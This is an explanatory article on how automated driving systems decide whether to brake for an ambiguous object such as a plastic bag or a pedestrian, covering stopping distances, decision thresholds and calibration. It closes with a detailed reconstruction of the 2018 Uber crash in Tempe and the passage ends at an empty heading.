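# Telling pedestrians from plastic bags: how self-driving cars decide whether to brake

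## What does a self-driving car decide when something appears in its lane?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human driver. It has to work out which things ahead matter and choose a suitable speed and path. A parked van in daylight is an ordinary case, but a plastic bag drifting across the lane is harder because it can briefly look like a person. The car must brake for a person, but it may drive through a bag, and in fast traffic it usually should.

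Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h along an unlit street when something pale moves into its lane about 40 metres ahead. It is roughly waist high and drifting sideways, and its outline keeps changing. It could be a windblown bag, or someone in a light coat stooping to pick up a dropped phone. At this speed, the car will reach that spot in just under three seconds.

### From sensors to brakes

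Most driverless cars carry three kinds of sensor. Cameras capture colour, texture and lettering, but they need light. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, which produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves and gives a coarser picture, but it directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the sensors' weaknesses with recordings of similar roads in different weather. Fog, rain and snow blur the camera images, and snowflakes fill the lidar data with dense clusters of false points.

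Companies differ on how many of these sensors a car needs. The robotaxi company Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units for its sixth-generation system, with a range of up to 500 metres. In February 2026, it announced that it would begin using that system without a human at the wheel (Waymo, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone.

What happens to the sensor data next depends on the car's design. In the classical design, the data pass through a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach for more than two decades. The modules would process the pale shape roughly as follows.

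*Detection* uses pixels and lidar points to find an object and estimate its position and rough size, usually as a box drawn around it. Whether the object is real can be uncertain, since steam or false lidar points can look like something solid. Autoware, an open-source driving system, expresses this uncertainty as an "existence probability" attached to every object it reports, according to the Autoware Foundation's documentation.

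*Classification* assigns the detected object to a category such as pedestrian, vehicle or unknown. Autoware reports the type together with a confidence level, so our shape might go forward as "pedestrian, 0.4" and "unknown, 0.6". (The numbers are invented, but a split of this kind is what one would expect from a poor view of an odd object.)

*Tracking* links detections over time so that the software can work out an object's speed and direction. One camera image shows where the shape is but very little about where it is going. A few successive images show that it is moving left at about walking pace, provided the software recognises it as the same object in each one. The software may fail to do this when the outline keeps changing.

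*Path prediction* estimates where the tracked object will be over the next several seconds. The object's category starts to matter a good deal at this stage. A pedestrian crossing at walking pace will probably still be in the lane when the car arrives. A bag might rise over the roof, blow back to the kerb or settle on the asphalt, so a forecast suited to pedestrians predicts its path poorly.

The *planner* is the part of the system that chooses the car's path and speed. It receives the list of objects, with their positions, speeds, categories and predicted paths, and produces a trajectory, which may have the car hold 50 km/h, slow gently, brake hard or move over. A control module then turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, so the car can revise its choice as its view improves.

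Advocates of this design value the separation because engineers can upgrade one module without touching the others, and can usually find the module responsible when something goes wrong. But each hand-over also loses information. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and lidar data, modules often pass on only selected descriptors such as position, velocity and acceleration, and errors accumulate from one stage to the next. In the scene above, the way the shape crumples may be the best clue that it is a bag, but the planner gets only a box, a velocity and a label. If the label is wrong, the planner has little to correct it with until new detections arrive.

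### When one network does the whole job

Developers have moved towards *end-to-end* driving in large part because of dissatisfaction with these hand-overs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system in which developers optimise the whole mapping, from sensor data to a driving action or path, as one learned policy. The best-known commercial case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network that handles everything from camera input to the car's controls.

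A network trained end to end can still have separate parts. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo made this point in an interview cited in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, explaining that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three parts in the company's own system: a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and still outputs named objects, a slower component that reasons about rare scenes, and a decoder that uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path. Many of the research systems in Guan and colleagues' survey also keep some form of detection and prediction.

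Either kind of network takes in sensor data and produces a path that slows for the pale shape or does not. The car therefore treats the shape as something to stop for or something to ignore, even if the network has no internal quantity that corresponds to "bag" and no engineer ever wrote a rule about bags. How easily anyone can find out why depends on the kind of network.

A self-driving car can stop safely even when its planner has failed to detect what is in front of it. On a private test track, a Motional robotaxi consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it had detected the cyclist. Researchers from MIT and Motional had fitted the car's learned planner with a tool that translates its internal reasoning into concepts such as "close to cyclist". According to MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the tool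 revealed that the model lacked the proper configuration to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have ended in a collision. The car stopped only because a separate emergency braking procedure cut in at close range, so it would have been wrong to count the stop as a success for the planner.

### Reactive and early decisions

A *reactive decision* is a choice to brake, steer or carry on that the system makes from what the sensors show now, with no time to gather much more evidence or ask a human. The choice about the pale shape is reactive because the car has under three seconds left, and a remote operator could hardly look at the video and answer in time. The car can't rely on its most sophisticated software either. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rates vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a chatbot's general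 knowledge, as good at interpreting unusual scenes but too slow for real-time control. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object emerges from behind a parked car, so the fast component has to handle it.

At the extreme, there is no longer anything useful to decide. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models react to sudden hazards, inserts objects into the path of a car in recorded scenes. With half a second of warning, 22% of the cases in one of its two collections and 28% in the other were unavoidable by braking: no constant deceleration of up to 8 m/s², which is close to a full emergency stop on a dry road, would have prevented the collision. At the longer warning times in the test, no case was unavoidable in this sense. (The calculation keeps the car on its original path, so it leaves out swerving.)

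The alternative is to slow down before the system has identified the object or even detected it. If the car in our scene had already dropped to 30 km/h because the street was dark, the same 40 metres would have given it nearly five seconds instead of three to find out what the shape was. This precaution does not depend on recognising bags or people, but it makes the car slower on every dark street, including the great majority where nothing appears.

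Research on collision avoidance makes a similar distinction. *REACT* (2025) contrasts measures of whether a car still has the room and capacity to avoid a crash under current conditions with methods that anticipate a risk and avoid it before it becomes acute. Driver-assistance systems widely measure danger by *time-to-collision*, the time until two road users would meet if both carried on as they are, because it is simple and quick to compute.

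The two kinds of decision overlap, because braking also gives the car more time to decide. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a computer model of human drivers. In one example, an oncoming vehicle strays towards the simulated driver's lane. At first the driver is too uncertain about where the vehicle will go to choose a way round it, so the driver mostly brakes sharply, with a little steering. The driver commits to an evasive path only once the vehicles are closer and there is less uncertainty. An ADS could similarly brake for the pale shape before identifying it. Whether that is wise depends on what is behind the car and how often such shapes turn out to be bags.

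### Four possible outcomes

If we set aside steering and degrees of braking, the car has two options and the shape has two possible identities.

| | The shape is a person | The shape is a bag |
|---|---|---|
| **The car brakes** | Correct response; the car avoids the person if it brakes soon enough | False alarm (false positive) |
| **The car carries on** | Miss (false negative) | Correct response; the car passes over or through the bag |

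A *miss* is a failure to respond to a real hazard, and a *false alarm* is a response to something that is harmless or not there. When a false alarm makthe car brake hard on a clear road, drivers and regulators call it *phantom braking*.

Both errors also happen with objects other than bags. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a paper on directing a car's perception to the parts of a scene that matter for its next move, gives examples of each from public collections of recorded driving. In one image, a first pass over the scene missed a car parked partly in the lane, with a person standing at its open boot, and the resulting plan was to keep the same speed. In another, the first pass drew one oversized box around several distant vehicles, and the plan was to brake hard. A closer look at selected parts of the image corrected both errors. A car is least able to take that closer look when its decision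 is reactive.

The table defines errors by what the car does, not by what the software calls the object. A system that labels a person "unknown" and stops has made no error in this sense. But a system that labels the person correctly may still make a fatal error if it predicts that they will step back onto the kerb and drives on. Better classification should reduce both kinds of error in the table, but it is only one part of the process, and a car might in principle respond well to objects it cannot identify.

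### Where the example comes from

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with a bicycle. That May, the technology publication The Information reported, from a leak, that the car's sensors had detected her but the software had decided "it didn't need to react right away", as quoted in Meyer (2018), *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*. The original article is behind a paywall, but a blog post, *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, reproduces the key passage. The passage gives "a plastic bag floating over a road" as an example of the "false positives" such software can ignore, meaning objects that would not be a problem for the vehicle. Uber executives reportedly believed the company had tuned its system too far towards ignoring objects. Fox Business' *Uber self-driving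 car accident caused by software flaw* repeated the story and mentioned "plastic bags or other light debris".

Four years later, Shie Mannor made a broader claim about bags and pedestrians. Mannor, a professor at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology, and co-leader of its centre for machine learning, was lecturing at an artificial intelligence conference on the limits of reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and reward. He asked why the method's success at chess and Go had not carried over to driving. Technion's *Why are autonomous cars afraid of flying plastic bags?* (2022) reports his answer that some things are very difficult for computers to identify. A human driver can recognise a pedestrian and also understands that a flying bag is no reason to swerve into the next lane, he said, but "computers still don't know how to make these distinctions."

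The Technion published this on 31 March 2022. Mannor added that he did not think the task was impossible, only "a long way off". The shorter version in the American Technion Society's *What's Next in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) omits this qualification. He was partly criticizing researchers and companies that, in his view, made promises without a scientific basis. Neither account includes measurements to support his own claim, and both predate Tesla's V12 and Waymo's current vehicles. His lecture remark is a reasonable starting point, but it needs to be tested against what cars do on the road.

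The claim that self-driving cars cannot reliably tell a person from a plastic bag could mean two things. The plain reading is that they usually cannot tell the two apart, which a record of their responses to each could show to be false. A more demanding reading is that nobody can put a reliable upper limit on how often they fail. If a fleet stopped for every pedestrian and no bags for a year, that would disprove the claim on the plain reading, but the fleet's makers might still be unable to say how many of the next ten million encounters would go wrong.

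## Why does the mistake matter more when there is no time to look again?

The car will reach the pale shape in three seconds, but it has much less time than that to decide whether to brake, because it needs distance to stop. Once the remaining distance is shorter than the stopping distance, even a perfect classification can only reduce the speed of the collision. On a longer approach, the next few camera images would often correct a wrong first classification without the passengers noticing.

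### How much road a stop needs

A car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) and braking at a constant 7 m/s² stops in about 29 metres. That distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, or 20.1² / (2 × 7).

This is too optimistic, because braking takes time to build up. If the software lets deceleration rise by no more than 5 m/s² each second (a *jerk* limit of 5 m/s³), the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. In that time it covers almost 26 metres and slows by only 4.9 m/s, to 15.2 m/s. It then needs another 16.5 metres to stop, for a total of about 42 metres. At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds, so it must begin braking at least that long before it would reach the object. Each second of delay before braking adds 20 metres to the distance it needs to stop.

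The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives both limits in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the Uber crash in Arizona. Uber chose these limits, and the car could brake harder. Local police calculated that it could have averaged 0.92 g on that road (1 g is 9.8 m/s²). From 45 mph, with the brakes fully on from the start, that would stop it in about 22 metres. Uber's software also delayed emergency braking for one second because the company was worried about false alarms, and at that speed the car travels 20 metres in a second.

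At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the same calculation gives a stopping distance of 9 metres with constant braking and 16 metres with the gradual build-up. The car must start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would reach the object, and a one-second delay adds 11 metres. The lower speed makes an even bigger difference to the time available to decide. If both cars first detect something 60 metres ahead, the car at 45 mph has 0.9 seconds before it must brake, and the car at 25 mph has 3.9 seconds. The car in the opening scene, travelling at 50 km/h with 40 metres to go, needs about 23 metres to stop, so it has roughly 1.2 seconds before it must brake.

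All these figures are for a dry road and brakes that respond at once. The simulations in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) include a 0.2-second delay before the brakes respond, which would add another 4 metres at 45 mph.

### What late braking still saves

A car that brakes too late to stop still hits the person more slowly than if it had not braked. The table extends the calculation above, with the same braking limits, to a car that starts braking after the last moment at which it could have stopped.

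| Start of braking | Impact speed from 45 mph | Risk of death | Impact speed from 25 mph | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In time | No impact | None | No impact | None |
| 0.5 s too late | 27 mph | About 4% | 19 mph | About 1% |
| 1 s too late | 37 mph | About 25% | 24 mph | About 2% |
| Never | 45 mph | About 60% | 25 mph | About 3% |

The risks come from a curve in Monfort and Mueller (2024), *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, a study of 202 crashes by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. On that curve, the risk of death is 10% for an impact at 31 mph, 25% at 37 mph, 50% at 42 mph and 75% at 48 mph. Each additional km/h multiplies the odds of death by about 1.13. Because the risk rises so steeply with speed, braking a second late is still well worth doing at 45 mph. It takes only 8 mph off the impact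 speed but more than halves the risk of death.

The percentages are rough. Most of the crashes happened in Michigan, the sample excludes children under 16, and the researchers had to reweight it because severe crashes were over-represented. The speed at which the risk of death reaches 10% also varies between studies, from 39 km/h in an analysis of American crashes from the 1990s to 50 km/h in Monfort and Mueller and 56 km/h in German data. The chance of a serious injury is already 32% at 25 mph (about 40 km/h), according to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary of the same research.

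### The probability at which a car should brake

The car may have to act before the classification is certain, so it needs a rule for when to brake. Let p be the probability that the shape is a person. Let C_false be the harm from a needless hard stop, and C_miss the harm from hitting a person. Suppose that correct responses cause no harm.

If the car brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the stop is wasted only when the shape is a bag. If it carries on, its expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

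p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability of a real hazard above which the car brakes. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The car should then brake for a shape that is 99.8% likely to be a bag.

The car doesn't always have to act on the most likely category. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general form of the rule and points out that it can be right to act as if one category were true when another is more likely. His example is a bank that declines a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

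Only the relative severity of the two mistakes matters, but somebody has to choose that ratio, and no measurement can establish how many needless stops are as bad as one person struck. The ratio should also change with the scene. If a lorry is close behind and a hard stop is ten times as bad as usual, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The threshold also rises when the car is already late. In the table above, braking one second late from 45 mph cuts the risk of death from about 60% to 25%. Counting deaths alone, braking still avoids a little over half of C_miss, so the threshold rises only from 0.10% to 0.17%.

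### Small probabilities have to be right

The rule works only if p is *calibrated*, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the shapes to which the model gives a 0.1% chance of being a person, about one in a thousand should be a person. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states that the best threshold equals the relative severity of the errors if the model is calibrated, but may not otherwise.

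With a threshold of 0.1%, the model's calibration matters at very low probabilities. Suppose it gives each shape in a group a 0.05% probability of being a person, when 0.5% of them are people. The car will keep driving towards all of them, although the true probability is five times the threshold. An engineer who checked only the most likely category would miss the error, because "bag" is correct for 99.5% of the group.

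The usual test scores don't help much here. Flores and colleagues show that choosing a model for its *accuracy*, the share of answers it gets right, assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, which implies a threshold of 50%. They searched 2,610 machine learning papers, probably few of them about cars, from three conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences. *Log loss*, a score that developers often use in training, penalises confident mistakes heavily. It is equivalent to an average over all possible thresholds, with extra weight on the extreme ones, so a threshold of 0.1% counts about 250 times as much as one of 50%. That makes it a better guide, though a model with a good average can still do badly at the one threshold the car uses.

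Checking calibration directly takes a lot of data. If testers collect 1,000 shapes that the model scored at 0.1% and find no person among them, that result would not be very surprising even if 0.3% of such shapes were people. Learned models also tend to be less well calibrated on unusual shapes, which are the ones that matter most.

### A million ambiguous objects

The balance between missed people and needless stops also depends on what share of the ambiguous objects are people. In an invented example, a fleet meets a million ambiguous objects in its lanes, of which 1,000 are people and 999,000 are bags. Its software misses 1 person in 10,000 and brakes for 1% of bags. The fleet can expect 0.1 misses, or one for every ten million objects, and about 9,990 needless stops. It also stops for about 1,000 people, so roughly ten of every eleven hard stops are for bags.

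Engineers can reduce needless stops by raising the threshold, but the cars will then fail to brake for more people. The table shows how both numbers might change with the threshold for the same software. In the last column, a needless stop counts as 1 and a person struck counts as 1,000.

| Setting | People missed | Bags braked for | Expected misses | Needless stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
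| Very low threshold | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.01 | 49,950 | 49,960 |
| Low threshold | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 9,990 | 10,090 |
| Higher threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1 | 1,998 | 2,998 |
| Very high threshold | 1 in 100 | 0.05% | 10 | 500 | 10,500 |

At a ratio of 1 to 1,000, the third setting does the least total harm, although cars using it hit ten times as many people as cars using the second. Moving from the third setting to the second would spare 0.9 people but cause 7,992 more needless stops, or almost 8,900 for each person spared. That trade is worthwhile only if hitting a person is at least that many times as bad as a needless stop. At a ratio of 1 to 100,000, the second setting does the least harm of the four. Better software would improve every row of the table, but someone would still have to choose a threshold.

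The car also needs base rates to interpret the model's output. Developers may train a classifier on equal numbers of people and bags so that it sees enough of each, but its probabilities for people will then be far too high on the road. Elkan proves a formula for correcting them, which holds if people and bags look the same in training as they do on the road. Suppose the classifier outputs 20% for an object. On a road where 1 in 1,000 ambiguous objects is a person, the corrected probability is about 0.025%, which is below our threshold. Outside a school, where it might be 1 in 10, the same image gives 2.7%, and the car should brake hard.

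### Waiting for another look

Another image usually improves the classification, because the object is closer and covers more pixels, and its movement gives the software more information. If the software mistakes a person for a bag in one frame out of ten, and the errors are independent, it will be wrong in three successive frames only once in a thousand times. But if the sensor scans ten times a second, a car going 45 mph travels two metres between scans.

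Pan and colleagues simulated an emergency braking monitor, a simple backup with its own lidar that watches the strip of road the car is about to cover and can brake if the main system has missed something. It normally waits until two or three consecutive scans agree, which keeps it from stopping for a single noisy reading but delays braking. In 200,000 simulated encounters, a small object the width of a pedestrian crossed in front of a car moving at 3 to 30 km/h. The monitor braked in only 1.12% of the 71,497 harmless crossings, but it gave no brake command in 24.2% of the 34,663 collisions that an immediate reaction would have avoided. When it did give a command, it did so on average 0.35 seconds before the impact would have happened.

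Waiting did not cause all of those misses. The monitor has other thresholds that also keep it from reacting, and the researchers did not vary the number of scans to isolate its effect. They defend this balance by arguing that the monitor is a last resort and that the main system should deal with any crossing it can see in time. Even so, reporting only the false-alarm rate of about 1% would have made the design look much better than it is.

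The larger difficulty is that successive frames are not independent evidence. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on how to argue that a perception system is safe, illustrates this with errors in locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent, but an error caused by the way the car's surface reflects light will recur in every frame. Similarly, a person in a coat that returns little laser light may be as hard to recognise in the third scan as in the first. If the chance of error in a single frame is one in ten, the chance of three wrong frames is then close to one in ten instead of one in a thousand.

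Errors of this kind can last a long time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a false object that software tracked for 19 seconds (39 frames), about 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 m/s. Checking with a second model may not help either. In road tests reported in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a person partly blocked the view of a stop sign, and in one run at 25 mph none of the models detected the sign.

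Consecutive missed detections are far more dangerous than the same number scattered over a drive. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and found that once the software detected the vehicle ahead about 75% of the time, detecting it more often did not further reduce collisions. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much greater effect.

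Even a brief gap in detection can be dangerous, because the software may have to start again when the object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which a car lost sight of the vehicle in front for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

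Assuming that misses are independent can also make a system look far safer than it is. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed one frame in ten at random, the chance that it would miss every frame in a given run of fourteen would be about one in a hundred trillion. If a single cause such as glare produced the misses, the true chance could be closer to how often the glare occurs.

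### Why not always brake?

One could object that a car in doubt should simply brake, without all this calculation, because stopping for a bag does no harm and hitting a person may kill them.

Some hard stops in traffic have injured people. If a needless stop did no harm, the threshold for braking would be zero and the objection would be right. Suppose a driver is following one second behind at 45 mph, a gap of 20 metres, and takes a second and a half to react. The driver covers 30 metres before touching the brakes, so if both cars brake equally hard, the second runs into the first. In a 2018 commentary on the Uber crash, the technology site Hackaday also said that a car that brakes too often annoys its passengers or gets hit from behind.

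In the invented fleet, always braking would mean 999,000 needless stops. If hitting a person counts as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, those stops are together almost as bad as never braking and hitting all 1,000 people. Always braking looks better on a quiet street at 25 mph with nobody behind, where a hard stop may mean a few seconds' delay and some spilled coffee. It looks much worse on a motorway, where the car would also have to stop for spray and steam as well as bags.

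These numbers don't rule out a more moderate version of the objection, that the car can brake gently while it looks again. *VLM-VPI* (2026), a system for responding to pedestrians that its developers tested in simulation, has four levels of braking, from 0.2 g to a theoretical maximum of 1 g. According to the paper, passengers typically don't notice the mildest level, though that may be optimistic.

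Suppose our car at 45 mph spends one second deciding and then brakes as hard as its limits allow. If it holds its speed during that second, it needs about 62 metres in all to stop. If it brakes at 0.2 g while it waits, it needs about 50, because it is moving more slowly and its brakes are already on when hard braking begins. The light braking saves 12 of the 20 metres that the extra second would have added. If the shape turns out to be a bag, the car has lost about 3.5 mph, which a driver following at a sensible distance should be able to handle easily.

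## Did a test car kill a woman because it took her for a plastic bag?

The idea that an Uber car mistook Elaine Herzberg for something like a plastic bag comes from Amir Efrati's May 2018 article in The Information. According to Gizmodo, his two sources had been briefed on Uber's internal inquiry. They said the cameras, lidar and radar had worked correctly and the fault lay in the software that decides which objects the car can ignore. Uber declined to discuss the story because of the official investigation, and Phoenix New Times' *Uber Autonomous Car Detected Pedestrian Before Fatal Impact but Didn't Stop* noted that the company's statement did not refute any of it.

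The article mentioned a floating bag only as an example of what such software can ignore, but some retellings made stronger claims. Ars Technica's *Software bug led to death in Uber's self-driving crash* (2018) said that the software had classified Herzberg as a "false positive" and decided not to stop for her.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, found this strange at the time. In *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, he pointed out that Herzberg was much larger than a bag or a bird and moved much more steadily. She had some rubbish bags on her bicycle, mostly hidden behind her body. He thought the software might conceivably have recognised the bags and missed the bicycle underneath, but he doubted it.

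In November 2019 the NTSB published a timeline of how the software had labelled Herzberg from first detection to impact. In that timeline, the software never labelled her a bag or dismissed her as a false alarm.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing North Mill Avenue in Tempe at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, pushing a bicycle at her left side. There was no crosswalk there. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

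The software had four labels for a detected object: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other", which meant unknown. To predict an object's path, it usually combined the object's earlier positions with a likely goal based on its label, such as continuing along its lane. The table shows the software's output for Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
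|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
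| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |
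| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

With Uber's braking limits, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. At that moment the software had detected Herzberg and labelled her a bicycle, the object she was pushing. Its fatal error was to predict that she would continue along the next lane, out of the car's way.

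The software came closest to taking her for a bag when it labelled her "other". It had no label for debris, so it would presumably have called a floating bag "other" too. But when she first intruded on the car's lane under that label, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round her rather than treat her as something the car could drive through.

### Each new label erased her movement

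A few sensor readings are enough to detect that a person is walking steadily across a road, because her position is closer to the car's lane in each one. Uber's software recorded those positions, but whenever it changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go.

When lidar first detected Herzberg, 5.2 seconds before impact, the software had no tracking history for her and could not work out her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. A second later it changed her label from "other" to "vehicle", which erased her history, and it made the same prediction. Once the new label had lasted 0.3 seconds, the software had a short history, but it combined this with the goal it normally gave to vehicles and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The next change of label erased that history too, as did several more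 in the following second and the change to "bicycle".

Templeton (2019), in *New NTSB report is out*, considers this a worse flaw than the wrong labels. He explains that labels often change from moment to moment in such systems, which is normally harmless because the software combines information from several frames. A car can avoid a pedestrian it hasn't recognised if it detects something crossing the road towards its lane.

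A bicycle seen from the side with a person next to it is hard to classify, which probably explains some of the trouble with the labels. Tracking an object without a stable label is also difficult, but Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, so the problem could evidently be solved.

### Unknown objects did not move

Uber's software also gave no goal to unknown objects, which it labeled "other", and treated their current position as fixed. It considered such an object a possible obstacle only if the object was directly in the car's path.

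This rule suits a traffic cone or a parked trailer, but when a person is walking towards the car's lane, it delays any response until she has reached the lane. Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification back to "other", it treated her as a motionless object beside the car's path, although she was getting closer to that path. A more cautious system might have slowed down because it could not identify the object.

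The label "pedestrian" might not have helped much either. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

Some press accounts simplified this. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the software "was programmed to ignore jaywalkers" and used crosswalks to classify pedestrians. The NTSB is partly responsible for the confusion. Its account of the facts says the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, but its analysis says the system could identify pedestrians and would not expect them to jaywalk. Templeton first reported the stronger claim, then corrected it. A reader's comment under his post quotes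 Ensar Becic, who led the investigation of the car's automation, making the weaker claim at the board's public meeting.

The weaker version is more likely to be right, because a rule for predicting the paths of pedestrians away from crosswalks would be pointless if the software could not label anyone there a pedestrian. Either way, Uber had reason to expect people to cross the road away from crosswalks. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they had met jaywalkers, and its training course prepared operators for jaywalking.

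### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking than the software's limits allowed. The software then began what Uber called *action suppression*. It held back any braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this delay began.

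Uber added this delay because it feared false alarms, and that fear was reasonable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving, though the NTSB does not say how many of those crashes followed a needless stop.

After the second was up, the software braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften the impact. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the gradual slowdown had begun by the time the operator took the wheel.

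The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much difference these rules made. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking force would still have been building up. Uber later let the braking force build up four times as fast. With that setting and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. On the IIHS risk curve, the risk of death is about 36% at 39 mph, 20% at 35 mph and 2% at 23 mph.

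These figures are based on brakes that respond instantly, and they don't account for the extra fraction of a second Herzberg would have had to move clear. They suggest that removing the delay would have done only limited good while the car still had to brake so gradually. Together, the two restrictions may have turned a crash she would probably have survived into a fatal one.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining this delay with a design that did not brake when a collision was unavoidable, which left the car with less protection if anything else failed.

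### How much of the leak was right

Efrati's sources were right that the sensors detected Herzberg and that the car reacted too late. Commenters on Templeton's *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* argued at length about whether the sources were right about the reason.

One view, which appears to be Templeton's, is that false alarms had nothing to do with how the software perceived Herzberg. Uber's software put her among the objects in other lanes, which a car normally tracks without braking for them. It did not discard her through a filter of the kind the leak seemed to describe, which driving software often uses to recognise and ignore blowing rubbish or exhaust fumes. The one-second delay was not a filter either, because the software started it in every emergency without checking whether the hazard was real.

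One commenter replies that the article never said the software had classified her as a false positive. It said that Uber had tuned the system to react less and had gone too far, and a one-second delay for fear of false alarms fits that description. The commenter thinks some delay is sensible, because an obstacle that suddenly appears on an empty road is usually a sensor error, and suggests 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels 2 to 6 metres.

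The reply is a fair reading of the passage, but the leak still does not explain the crash. The software had failed to predict Herzberg's path for more than four seconds before the delay began, and by then the car could no longer stop for her within Uber's limits. Even the leak's defender concedes that the delay probably did not cause the crash. Fear of false alarms made the impact worse, but it does not explain why the car was still heading towards her at 43 mph.

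The NTSB lists the labels, the predicted paths and the car's responses, and notes that path prediction also depended on many other factors. Some uncertainty remains, partly because it does not describe how Uber had set the thresholds at which the software accepted a sensor reading as an object. Templeton speculates that "possible special tuning" of these thresholds was among the causes, because Uber was preparing a demonstration ride for its chief executive. A comment that appears to be his says the reporter, when challenged, denied having misunderstood the leak.

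### The operator and the probable cause

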